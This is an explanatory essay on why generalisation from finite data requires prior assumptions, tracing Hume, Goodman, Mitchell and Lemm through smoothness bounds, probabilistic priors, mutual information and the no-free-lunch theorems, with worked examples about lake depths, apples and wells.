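# Why generalisation from finite data depends on prior knowledge, and whether such priors can be measured

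## Training cases, untested cases and the assumptions that link them

In statistics and machine learning, generalisation means using measurements of an unknown function at some inputs to predict its output at inputs nobody has measured. A doctor generalises from past patients to the next one, and a spam filter generalises from messages people have already sorted to new ones. This requires an assumption, beyond the measurements themselves, that connects the measured inputs to the rest, and different assumptions give different predictions from the same data. Philosophers have argued about the general problem for centuries, and computer scientists had a precise version of it by 1980. In the late 1990s the German physicist Jörg Lemm added that checking the assumption seems to take as many measurements as testing the remaining inputs directly. If that is correct, nobody can measure the assumption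 on which learning depends, even though people and machines do learn.

### Five soundings in a lake

Someone rows in a straight line across a lake 200 metres wide and measures its depth with a weighted rope at 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180 metres from the near shore. The depths are 3, 6, 7, 5 and 2 metres. How deep is the lake at 120 metres?

Most people would say about 6 metres. But the five readings would be the same if there were a pit 40 metres deep at that spot, or a rock that almost broke the surface. People arrive at "about 6" by combining the readings with their belief that lake beds rarely have cliffs.

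The unknown function here takes a position and returns a depth. If we count only whole metres, it has 201 inputs. The five that the rower measured are the *training cases*, inputs whose measured outputs are given to the learner. The learner may be a person, a statistical procedure or a computer program. The other 196 are *untested cases*, whose outputs nobody has measured and the learner must predict.

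A *prior* is whatever the learner assumes about the unknown function beyond the training cases. It can be a hard constraint, such as "the depth never changes by more than half a metre per metre travelled", or a probability distribution over possible lake beds that gives gentle ones higher probability than jagged ones. The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions the learner may choose from. A learner that considers only parabolas has in effect adopted a hard constraint, even if nobody thought of it as one.

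*Inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training cases equally well. It differs slightly from a prior, which is a claim about the lake that can be true or false. A program that joins neighbouring soundings with straight lines has an inductive bias, even if its programmer has no opinion about lakes. It will estimate the depth at the 120-metre mark as 6 metres, halfway between the neighbouring soundings of 7 and 5 metres. The same bias will produce good estimates on some lakes and bad ones on others.

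### Hume on unobserved cases

The classical source for the worry is the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the stock example, bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far. As Henderson observes in *The Problem of Induction*, this seems to justify expecting the next similar piece to nourish them too. The question is what argument supports the step from the earlier pieces to the next one.

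If reason led us from observed cases to unobserved ones, it would need the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, Hume rejects two kinds of argument for this principle. A strict demonstration fails because we can clearly conceive of a change in the course of nature, and whatever we can clearly conceive is at least possible. An argument from experience is circular because every such argument already assumes the principle.

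Hume then considers the reply that an object's past effects reveal a power in it, and that this power guarantees the same effects in future. He grants the power for the sake of argument. But people perceive only the colour, texture and similar qualities of the next loaf, and whether these qualities will accompany the same power again is what is in dispute. Answering that they always have raises the same question again, without end. Hume concludes that we "suppose, but are never able to prove" that unobserved objects resemble those we have observed.

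Predicting frequencies instead of certain outcomes does not avoid the problem. Hume's example in *Of the probability of causes* is a merchant fleet. Someone who has long observed that nineteen ships in twenty return will, on seeing twenty leave port, expect nineteen to return. This expectation rests on the same supposition as the bread example. Hume says that supposition "is not founded on arguments of any kind" and comes from habit. In the terms used above, he described an inductive bias that people have, gave a psychological account of it, and denied that they have any argument for the corresponding prior.

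### Goodman on which pattern to continue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that granting what Hume questioned, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, settles much less than it appears to. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" thus fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about every emerald first examined from that date on. Assuming that the pattern will continue gives no basis for choosing between them, because both continue a pattern.

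The lake soundings also fit more than one curve. Given any smooth curve through the five soundings, we can add $10\sin^2(\pi(x-20)/40)$, where $x$ is the position in metres. This term is zero at 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180, so the new curve also passes through every sounding. The term adds evenly spaced troughs, so the new curve is 10 metres deeper than the old one midway between soundings. At the 120-metre mark, it gives a depth of 16 metres instead of 6.

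Goodman argued that whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. This was his reply to the natural objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition includes a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so the definition of "green" would include the date.

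*Limitations*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a small example with the same structure, in which three yes/no variables $x$, $y$ and $z$ describe every case. Three other variables describe the same cases equally well. Let $a$ be true when an odd number of $x$, $y$, $z$ are true, $b$ when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is true, and $c$ when exactly one of $y$ and $z$ is true. The rule "an odd number of $x$, $y$, $z$ are true" needs a large decision tree in the original variables but is just $a$ in the new ones. Similarly, "an odd number of $a$, $b$, $c$ are true" looks complicated but is equivalent to $y$. A learner that always picks the simplest rule will therefore make different predictions depending on which variables it is given.

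The textbook plays down this problem, arguing that language has evolved to be useful, so simplicity in the usual vocabulary is a reasonable guide. Goodman gave a similar answer, that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions, and "grue" is not. Both answers may well be sensible, but they rely on something other than the emeralds.

### Mitchell's learner without a bias

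The computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no inductive bias can classify only the examples it has seen. Such a learner admits every possible function and rejects only those that conflict with a training case. The result can be checked by counting the functions that remain.

To see why, suppose a shopper wants to know which apples at a market are sweet. Apples are red or green, large or small, soft or firm, so there are eight kinds. A function labels each kind sweet or sour, and there are $2^8 = 256$ of these. The shopper tastes six of the eight kinds. The functions that agree with all six tastings make up what Mitchell called the *version space*, and here it has four members:

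| Remaining function | Green, small, soft | Green, small, firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sweet | sweet |
| 2 | sweet | sour |
| 3 | sour | sweet |
| 4 | sour | sour |

For each untasted kind, two functions give "sweet" and two give "sour". A seventh tasting would leave two functions in the version space, one giving "sweet" for the last kind and the other "sour". A single function remains only once the shopper has tasted every kind and has nothing left to predict.

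The even split is no accident of this example. Take any function in the version space and any untested case, and flip the function's label on that case alone. The result still agrees with all the training cases, so it belongs to the version space too. Flipping sorts the whole version space into pairs whose members disagree about the case in question, and so exactly half the functions fall on each side, however many training cases there are. The numbers also grow fast. With $m$ yes/no features there are $2^m$ kinds of case and $2^{2^m}$ functions, which for ten features means 1,024 kinds and a number of functions that runs to 309 digits. As the textbook's treatment puts the matter, each distinct training case fixes one entry in a function's table and leaves all the other entries free. (This is a count of functions, and the no-free-lunch theorems later turned counts of this sort into statements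 about error rates.)

Suppose the shopper now has a bias, and the hypothesis class contains only the eight functions that depend on at most one of the three features: "all sweet", "all sour", and two for each feature. The shopper tastes a large firm red apple, which is sweet, and a large firm green one, which is sour. Size and firmness were the same both times, so neither can explain the difference. Only one function fits both tastings, which is that red apples are sweet and green ones sour. The shopper can now predict the taste of all six remaining kinds. If sweetness in fact depends on colour and firmness together, some of those predictions are wrong, and the shopper cannot tell this from the two tastings.

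Mitchell defined a bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their agreement with the training cases. He wanted researchers to make their biases explicit and to ask what justified them, and he named factual knowledge of the domain as one legitimate source. That leaves open how anyone acquires this knowledge.

### Lemm's argument

Jörg Lemm wanted to build learning systems for problems with very few data. *How to Implement A Priori Information* (Lemm, 1998) uses the example of completing a picture of a face from a handful of pixels. The pixels do not determine the picture, but everybody knows that a face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth at roughly typical distances. Most of the paper is a mathematical method for including such prior knowledge in the calculation. When the result depends so heavily on the prior, it matters a good deal whether the prior is right.

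Lemm had already raised these doubts in *Prior Information and Generalized Questions* (1996), a memo he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He remarked there that training examples can be measured, while for properties such as smoothness the possibility of measurement is "often quite unclear". Smoothness concerns every point of the lake at once, while a sounding concerns only one. His fullest statement came a few years later in *A priori information and a posteriori control*, a section of the manuscript that Johns Hopkins University Press published as *Bayesian Field Theory* (2003).

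The argument applies only when there are more possible test cases than anyone can measure. This is always true when the input is continuous, such as exact position on the lake. The argument has four steps.

1. Training data alone settle nothing about untested cases. In the 1998 version, someone has measured $h(x_1) = 2$ and wants to know $h(x_2)$. Without a known relation between the two values the task is hopeless. Lemm anticipates the reply that with enough data the prior stops mattering, as some theorems seem to prove. Those theorems, he answers, hold only where somebody has already restricted the hypotheses sufficiently, and "prior" in them means only what is assumed on top of that restriction.

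2. Learning reformulates the data and the prior. If one knows in addition that $h(x_2) - h(x_1) = 5$, then $h(x_2) = 7$ follows by addition. More elaborate algorithms do more elaborate sums, but on this view they too only rearrange what the data and the prior already contain.

3. The prior therefore needs an empirical basis. A different assumed relation would have given a different $h(x_2)$, and by varying the prior one can obtain any answer at all. Unless something ties the prior to the world in the way that measurement ties the training data to it, there is no reason to expect the prediction to be of any use.

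4. Measuring the prior seems to be impossible. It has to link every possible test case to the training data, and there are as many links to check as there are untested cases. On the lake this would mean establishing 196 differences in depth, one for each position that the rower skipped, and the rower could have sounded those 196 positions instead.

Hume and Mitchell had between them already made the first step, and Lemm describes the resulting difficulty as the old problem of induction. His version is narrower than Hume's, because the 1996 memo separates two sorts of assumption. A *local* assumption concerns a single input, for instance that a second sounding at the 20-metre mark would again give 3 metres. A *nonlocal* assumption connects different inputs. Hume's doubt covers both, since he would ask why the lake should have the same depth tomorrow. Lemm takes local assumptions for granted,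 and his fourth step concerns only nonlocal ones. Sounding all 201 positions would therefore fully resolve Lemm's difficulty but leave Hume's untouched. Lemm's claim is also easier to examine, because it concerns how many measurements a certain job requires, and one can try to do the job with fewer.

Lemm took it as a fact that learning can succeed, and he thought it very unlikely that people find correct priors by luck. He inferred that there must be some way to control priors empirically. He thought this control comes from measuring the test cases, when one can enforce an assumption that one could not have verified beforehand.

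## How data and a prior constraint combine into a prediction

Lemm's second step, that learning reformulates the data and the prior, is easiest to judge on a problem small enough to solve by hand, such as this one from *A priori information and a posteriori control*. An unknown function $h$ has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and we have measured $h(x_1) = 5$. With only this measurement, $h(x_2)$ could be anything. If we also assume that the two outputs differ by at most 2, then $h(x_2)$ must lie between 3 and 7.

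If we had assumed a limit of 0.5, the predicted interval would have been 4.5 to 5.5, and a limit of 100 would have given −95 to 105. The measurement, which is the same in all three cases, determines the centre of the interval, and the assumed limit determines its width. More computing power would not change the intervals.

### From one measurement to many

For functions with many inputs we need a limit that depends on distance, since two neighbouring points on a lake bed should differ less than two distant ones. The standard choice is a smoothness bound, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition:

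$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le L\,|x - x'| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the steepest average slope the function may have between any two points. On the lake, $L = 0.5$ means the depth changes by at most half a metre per metre travelled.

Each training case $(x_i, y_i)$ now gives its own interval for the output at a new input $x$, running from $y_i - L|x - x_i|$ to $y_i + L|x - x_i|$. The true value has to lie in all of these intervals at once, so it lies in their overlap:

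$$\max_i \big(y_i - L|x - x_i|\big) \;\le\; h(x) \;\le\; \min_i \big(y_i + L|x - x_i|\big).$$

Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, builds a prediction program directly on this formula. The program has no training phase. It stores the measurements and computes the two edges when given a new input.

No algorithm can narrow the interval without a further assumption. As a function of $x$, the upper edge is the minimum of the terms $y_i + L|x - x_i|$, each of which respects the bound. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a short proof that the smaller of two functions that respect the bound also respects it. The upper edge therefore respects the bound, and if the data are consistent with the bound, it passes through every data point. The same is true of the lower edge and of any weighted average of the two. So every value in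 the interval is taken by some function that fits the data and satisfies the prior.

Suppose $h(0) = 5$ and $h(3) = 9$, and we want to predict $h(1)$. The new input is 1 away from the first measured input and 2 away from the second.

| Assumed $L$ | Interval from $h(0) = 5$ | Interval from $h(3) = 9$ | Overlap: possible values of $h(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 to 15 | −11 to 29 | −5 to 15 |
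| 2 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 13 | 5 to 7 |
| 4/3 | 11/3 to 19/3 | 19/3 to 35/3 | exactly 19/3 |
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 7 to 11 | none |

With $L = 10$, the more distant measurement contributes nothing, because its interval contains the nearer one's. With $L = 2$, the more distant measurement raises the lower edge of the prediction from 3 to 5. With $L = 4/3$, the prediction is a single number. The function has to climb by 4 over a distance of 3, which requires the maximum permitted slope, so it must run in a straight line between the measurements. With $L = 1$, no function fits both measurements, so data can refute a bound that is too small.

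The midpoint of the interval is the single guess that minimises the largest possible error. It is 5 for $L = 10$ and 6 for $L = 2$, so the prior changes the guess as well as the margin of error. Joining the measurements with a straight line gives 19/3, or about 6.33, whatever the value of $L$. Under $L = 2$, this guess can be off by up to 1.33, compared with 1 for the midpoint. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, note that any method whose answer fits the data and satisfies the prior has a worst-case error at most twice the best achievable. Drawing straight lines between soundings is therefore reasonable for anyone who believes in a smoothness bound, even without knowing $L$, but giving a margin of error requires $L$.

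On the lake, the bound of half a metre per metre gives a depth between −3 and 15 metres at the 120-metre mark. A depth cannot be negative, so the range is 0 to 15 metres. This excludes the 40-metre-deep pit and, narrowly, the wavy curve from the discussion of Goodman, which has a depth of 16 metres there. The rock just below the surface remains possible. A bound of 0.1 metres per metre narrows the range to between 5 and 7 metres, which excludes the rock too.

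The second prior was that depths are never negative, and the prediction had to lie in the range that both priors allowed. Beliakov discusses another common prior, that the output only rises with the input, which pharmacologists may assume about the response to a dose. If $h$ in the table can only rise, $h(1)$ has to lie between 5 and 9, so for $L = 10$ the width of the interval shrinks from 20 to 4. Halving $L$ instead would have reduced the width only to 10.

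### The cost of many dimensions

Under a smoothness bound, the midpoint is wrong by at most $L$ times the distance to the nearest measurement. Krieg and Ullrich show that no method can guarantee a smaller error. Suppose every measurement is zero, and consider the function whose value at each point is $L$ times the distance to the nearest measured point. This function and its negative both respect the bound and are zero at every measured point. A learner can't tell them apart from the data, so any prediction it makes at a point is wrong for one of them by at least the function's value there. Mathematicians call such a function a *fooling function*.

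Accuracy therefore depends on the largest distance between any input and its nearest measurement. For inputs between 0 and 1, $n$ measurements make this distance smallest when they are placed at the midpoints of $n$ equal segments. Every input is then within $1/(2n)$ of a measurement, so the error is at most $L/(2n)$. Guaranteeing an error of at most $\varepsilon$ takes about $L/(2\varepsilon)$ measurements.

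Most learning problems have more than one input. A doctor might record ten quantities about each patient, and if we rescale each of them to run from 0 to 1, a patient becomes a point in a ten-dimensional cube. Let the distance between two patients be the largest difference in any one quantity (the maximum norm). The segments now become small cubes with sides of length $2\varepsilon/L$. With $d$ quantities, filling the large cube takes about

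$$\left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

of them, with one measurement in each. For $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 5 measurements when $d = 1$, 25 when $d = 2$, and 9,765,625 when $d = 10$. Nor is there a more economical arrangement. Each measurement guarantees the required accuracy only within a cube of side 0.2 around it, and fewer than $5^{10}$ such cubes cannot fill the space. Somewhere in the gaps the fooling function exceeds 0.1.

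Benning (2021), in *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning*, describes the same grid for a different task, finding a function's lowest value to within $\varepsilon$. If an opponent answers each query and chooses the function only afterwards, they can always put the minimum in the last cell searched. With 11 inputs, $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the search takes more than $10^{22}$ evaluations, which Benning equates to millions of years of computing.

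All these difficulties arise even when the smoothness bound is true and $L$ is known. In ten dimensions, such a bound provides almost no useful guarantee from a few thousand measurements.

Assuming a stronger kind of smoothness helps for some definitions of smoothness, but not for all. Krieg and Ullrich report a theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski about infinitely smooth functions of $d$ inputs whose values and partial derivatives of every order lie between −1 and 1. For these functions, fewer than $2^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ measurements cannot guarantee an error below 1 everywhere. A learner who measures nothing and always answers 0 is already never wrong by more than 1, so with 100 inputs the first quadrillion measurements do not improve the guarantee.

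Assumptions about structure can do much better. Krieg and Ullrich list several that avoid the exponential growth, one being that the function is a sum of parts, each depending on only a few inputs. Take the simplest version, in which each of the ten quantities makes a separate contribution:

$$h(x) = h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_{10}(x_{10}).$$

Suppose we measure the centre of the cube, where every quantity is 0.5, and then vary one quantity at a time, setting it to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 while the others stay at 0.5. These 41 measurements give the change that each quantity causes at five positions, and every value of a quantity is within 0.1 of one of those positions. If $L_i$ is the steepest slope of the $i$-th contribution, the total error is at most $0.1 \times (L_1 + \dots + L_{10})$. The slopes add up to at most $L = 1$, because all ten quantities may change at once. The total error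 is therefore at most 0.1, an accuracy that otherwise took 9.8 million measurements.

Assuming that the contributions add reduces the data needed because it links cases that are far apart. Under the smoothness bound alone, a measurement is informative about a small cube around it. If the contributions also add, it is informative about every patient who shares one of the ten values, however different the patient is otherwise. A doctor who wrongly assumes that the contributions add, for example when two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, will make confident errors over much of the range of possible patients.

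### Priors that assign probabilities

A smoothness bound divides functions into possible and impossible ones. Often our beliefs are less definite, for instance that steep slopes are possible but rare. A probabilistic prior can express such beliefs, and it also lets us measure how strongly two cases are linked.

Take two neighbouring wells, each either clean or contaminated. Before any test, a water engineer assigns these probabilities to the four combinations:

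| | Second well clean | Second well contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| First well clean | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First well contaminated | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before any test, the second well has a probability of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 of being contaminated. If the engineer tests the first well and finds contamination, only the bottom row of the table is left, and the probability for the second well rises to 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. The engineer can generalise to the second well without sampling it because the table gives equal outcomes a higher probability than unequal ones.

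If all four entries had been 0.25, the same test would have left the second well's probability at 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. These entries form a *factorial prior*, under which the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities, $p(y_1, y_2) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2)$. Dividing by $p(y_1)$ to account for the measurement gives back $p(y_2)$. Lemm points out that a learner that starts from a factorial prior cannot generalise from training cases to others, however many measurements it makes.

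Mitchell's learner without a bias is in this position. If the shopper at the market gives equal probability to all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds of apple, each kind is sweet with probability one half, independently of the rest. The version space therefore splits evenly on any kind the shopper has not tried. A factorial prior can still be informed. An engineer may have good grounds for being 95 per cent sure of each well separately, and may predict very well, but the tests never change the prediction for a well that nobody has tested.

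The strength of the link between two outputs is their *mutual information*:

$$M(Y_1, Y_2) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p(a, b)\, \ln \frac{p(a, b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ run over the possible values of the first and the second output, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their separate probabilities. The fraction compares the probability of a combination with what it would be if the outputs were independent. Under a factorial prior every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the sum. For the engineer's table the result is

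$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.25} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.19$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If one well settled the state of the other completely, the mutual information would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The engineer's prior is thus a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect link.

For quantities such as depth, a common probabilistic prior is a *Gaussian process*. Under it, the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to several variables. Two points are enough to show how it works. Let both outputs have mean 0 and variance 1 before any measurement, and let their correlation be $\rho$. We can then write the second output as

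$$y_2 = \rho\, y_1 + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; z,$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $y_1$. If someone measures $y_1 = y$, the first term becomes the number $\rho y$, and only $z$ remains uncertain. The prediction for $y_2$ thus has mean $\rho y$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$.

Suppose someone who knows the region expects lake depths of about 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres and a correlation of 0.9 between points 20 metres apart. A sounding of 7 metres is one standard deviation above the mean, so the prediction for a point 20 metres away is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, or 6.8 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres. If the correlation is 0.5, the prediction falls to 6 metres and its standard deviation grows to about 1.7 metres. If the correlation is zero, the prior is factorial and the prediction stays at 5 metres whatever the sounding.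 The mutual information between the two depths is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, or about 0.83, 0.14 and 0 nats for these correlations.

In this model, the standard deviation of the prediction depends on $\rho$ and not on the sounding. A reading of 30 metres, which the prior makes extremely improbable, would therefore leave the learner exactly as confident about the neighbouring point as a reading of 5 metres. A person who saw the 30-metre reading would begin to doubt the prior, but the formula does not allow for the prior being wrong unless someone adds that possibility.

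In practice $\rho$ falls with distance, and how fast it falls plays much the same role as $L$. A prior can also penalise slopes directly. Lemm makes a function less probable the larger the integral of its squared slope, $\int (dh/dx)^2\,dx$. Among all curves through a set of exact soundings, the one with the smallest integral runs straight from each sounding to the next. So the program that joins soundings with straight lines gives the most probable curve under this prior, even though its programmer had no beliefs about lakes.

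*Field Theories for Learning Probability Distributions* (Bialek, Callan and Strong, 1996) uses a similar penalty where the unknown function is a probability distribution and the data are samples from it. The penalty is meant to rule out a distribution with a narrow peak at every sample, which would fit the data perfectly. Penalising slopes is enough in one dimension, but in $D$ dimensions the penalty must apply to derivatives of order greater than $D/2$. Otherwise, the functions that the prior generates are so rough that specifying one to finite precision takes an infinite amount of information. With ten inputs, this means penalising sixth derivatives. It is hard to see how anyone would form an opinion about the sixth derivatives of an unknown function, so the difficulty found with the grid remains when the unknown function is a probability distribution.

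### Two uniform priors and Laplace's rule

Suppose a new drug has helped nine of the first ten patients, and we want to know how probable it is that the drug will help the eleventh. We might try to avoid choosing a prior by treating all possibilities alike.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. Assume that the drug helps each patient with the same unknown probability $\theta$, independently of the others once $\theta$ is fixed, and that before the trial all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 are equally probable. The probability of a particular sequence with $s$ successes and $f$ failures is then

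$$\int_0^1 \theta^s (1-\theta)^f\, d\theta = \frac{s!\,f!}{(s+f+1)!}.$$

For nine successes and one failure this is 1/110. For the same sequence followed by another success it is 1/132. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that the drug will help the eleventh patient, which is 110/132 = 5/6. In general, after $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the probability that the next patient is a success is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$.

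A different prior gives equal probability to each of the $2^{11}$ possible records of successes and failures for eleven patients. Two of these records begin with the ten observed results, one ending in a success and the other in a failure, so the probability of success for the eleventh patient is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after ten successes in ten, or after a thousand in a thousand.

Both priors are uniform and could pass for a statement of ignorance, but one is uniform over sequences and the other, Laplace's, is uniform over $\theta$. The uniform prior over sequences is factorial, so it amounts to certainty that the drug works like the toss of a fair coin. Laplace's prior links the patients through $\theta$. For the first two patients it gives probabilities of 1/3 to two successes, 1/3 to two failures and 1/6 to each mixed result. This is a milder version of the engineer's table, with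 a mutual information of about 0.06 nats. Most people will sensibly prefer 5/6 to 1/2 here, because they already believe that patients respond to drugs in similar ways.

### How measurements use up the links

In Laplace's example, early patients change the forecast more than later ones. The first success raises the probability of success for the next patient from 0.50 to 0.67. After nine successes in ten patients, another success raises it only from 0.83 to 0.85. Over those ten patients, the mutual information between the next two patients' outcomes drops from about 0.06 nats to less than 0.003.

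Lemm regards this as a general feature of learning. Under a factorial prior, the mutual information is zero. Knowledge that connects different inputs, such as a smoothness assumption, raises it. Training data, which concern one input at a time, tend to lower it again.

For exact measurements we can work out how fast this happens. With more than two cases, Lemm takes the total mutual information to be the sum of the entropies of the separate outputs minus the entropy of all outputs together, where entropy is the average of $-\ln p$. Subtracting the total after a measurement of case $i$ from the total before it gives, on average over the possible results,

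$$\sum_{j \ne i} M(Y_i, Y_j).$$

On average, the total therefore falls by the sum of the information that the measurement provides about each of the other cases separately, though a single surprising result can raise it. With two wells, the total is 0.19 nats, and the first test reduces it to zero.

Lemm illustrated the decline with a simulation that had two inputs and four candidate functions, one for each way of assigning +1 or −1 to the inputs. He drew 50 noisy measurements, each equally likely to come from either input, and updated the candidates' probabilities after each one. The mutual information soon fell almost to zero. In one run, unlucky early data made a wrong candidate the most probable. The links between the inputs disappeared before this error was corrected, so only further measurements at the affected input could correct it.

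A learner that knows the whole function also has zero mutual information, since it has nothing left to predict. Zero can therefore indicate either complete knowledge or a complete inability to generalise. It also follows that a learner relies most on its prior at the beginning, when it has the least data for checking whether the prior is wrong.

### Does learning only rearrange information?

Every prediction in these examples followed from the data and the prior by calculation, so anyone who had both could check it without new measurements from the lake or the wells. To that extent, Lemm is right to call learning "merely a reformulation" of available knowledge. Any algorithm that narrowed the interval of 3 to 7 further would, whether or not its designer knew it, depend on an additional assumption.

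The data still contribute to the prediction. The assumption that two outputs differ by at most 2 gives no prediction until someone measures one of them. If $h(x_1) = 50$, the other output must lie between 48 and 52. In the apple example, considering only functions of a single feature cut the 256 candidates to 8, which is five halvings, and the two tastings cut the 8 to 1, which is three more. This is consistent with Lemm's account, since he counts the training data among the things that learning reformulates. On his account, learning cannot work from the data alone.

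People can accept the data and the constraint without knowing what they imply together. A person may believe that $h(0) = 5$, that $h(3) = 9$ and that the slope never exceeds 1, without noticing that these beliefs conflict. Subtraction is enough to find the conflict with two measurements, but checking every pair among a hundred thousand measurements in ten dimensions takes about five billion comparisons.

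Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power when it holds that deterministic processing cannot increase the information in data. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the classical measures the trained program contains almost no information beyond them, yet it plays better than any human. Theorems that mathematicians derive from axioms are a similar case. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, by which computation can create information. This measure, *epiplexity*, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

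Their argument is a good reason to drop the word "merely", but it does not weaken the part of Lemm's claim that matters for generalisation. The rules of a board game determine the value of every position, so AlphaZero only had to work out what they already implied. A learner cannot work out the depth at the 120-metre mark from the five soundings, however much it computes, unless it also has a prior that links that spot to the others.

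## What follows when no prior is assumed: the no-free-lunch theorems

Mitchell's learner without a bias makes no predictions about untested cases, though it could still guess the unknown function's values there. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a group of results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all ways of guessing do equally well on average over all functions. The mathematics is elementary, but people dispute whether that average is relevant to the learners we actually use.

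### Counting the errors

The shopper who had tasted six of the eight kinds of apple was left with four functions. Suppose the shopper predicts that both remaining kinds are sweet. The prediction is right about both kinds under one function, right about one kind under two functions, and wrong about both under the last. The error rates are therefore 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which average 1/2.

Any other pair of predictions has the same four error rates in a different order. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows this with bowls of oatmeal instead of apples. It makes no difference whether the shopper consulted an expert, ran a computer program or tossed a coin. With $k$ untested kinds, every set of predictions is wrong about exactly $j$ of them under $\binom{k}{j}$ functions. For ten untested kinds, every set is entirely right under 1 of the 1,024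 possible functions and half right under 252.

Feedback after each guess does not help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider someone who predicts every morning whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing how it tasted on the previous days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 rules for predicting. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. The rule "expect what you had yesterday" therefore has the same overall record across the 8 histories as the rule "expect the opposite".

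### The theorem of Wolpert and Schaffer

The *off-training-set error* of a learner is its error rate on inputs that did not occur in the training data. Let there be $N$ possible inputs and two possible outputs, and let $\mathrm{err}(A, f)$ be the expected off-training-set error of learner $A$ when the true function is $f$. Then for every learner $A$, and any number of distinct training inputs smaller than $N$,

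$$\frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{f} \mathrm{err}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

To prove this, we fix the training inputs and group the $2^N$ functions by their values on those inputs. Within a group, the learner receives the same data and so makes the same predictions, and by the count above its average error is 1/2. The average over all groups is therefore also 1/2. This is true for every choice of training inputs, so the result does not depend on how they are chosen.

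The theorem also covers cases where two apples of the same kind can taste different. Each kind then has its own probability of being sweet, and the average gives equal weight to every combination of these probabilities. The expected error is again 1/2.

Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) described the result as a balance, where equally bad performance in some situations must offset good performance in others. AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) gives a quantitative counterpart for kernel regression, a method that predicts a weighted sum of the training outputs, with weights that depend on how similar the inputs are. Each measure of similarity has a set of basic patterns that can be combined to form any function. The *learnability* of a pattern is roughly the fraction of it that the method recovers, and the learnabilities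 of all the patterns add up to exactly the number of training cases. A change to the measure of similarity that helps the method learn smooth patterns therefore makes it learn other patterns worse.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert's best-known example concerns *cross-validation*, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. One sets aside part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the part set aside (usually repeating this with different parts). In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines scientist A, who uses cross-validation, and scientist B, who uses *anti-cross-validation*, picking the candidate with the most errors. Both procedures turn training data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both, and their average off-training-set errors are equal.

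We can check this by hand with apples. The two candidates are "call every kind sweet" and "call every kind sour". Neither needs training, so A predicts the majority taste among the six apples tasted, and B predicts the minority taste. If there is a tie, each picks a candidate at random. The table gives their average errors on the two untasted kinds when every choice of six kinds to taste is equally likely.

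| Sweet kinds, out of eight | Number of functions | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 31/56 | 25/56 |
| 4 | 70 | 5/7 | 2/7 |

Both errors average exactly 1/2 over the 256 functions. B does well on functions that make four kinds sweet and four sour because, if most of the six tasted are sweet, the other two must both be sour.

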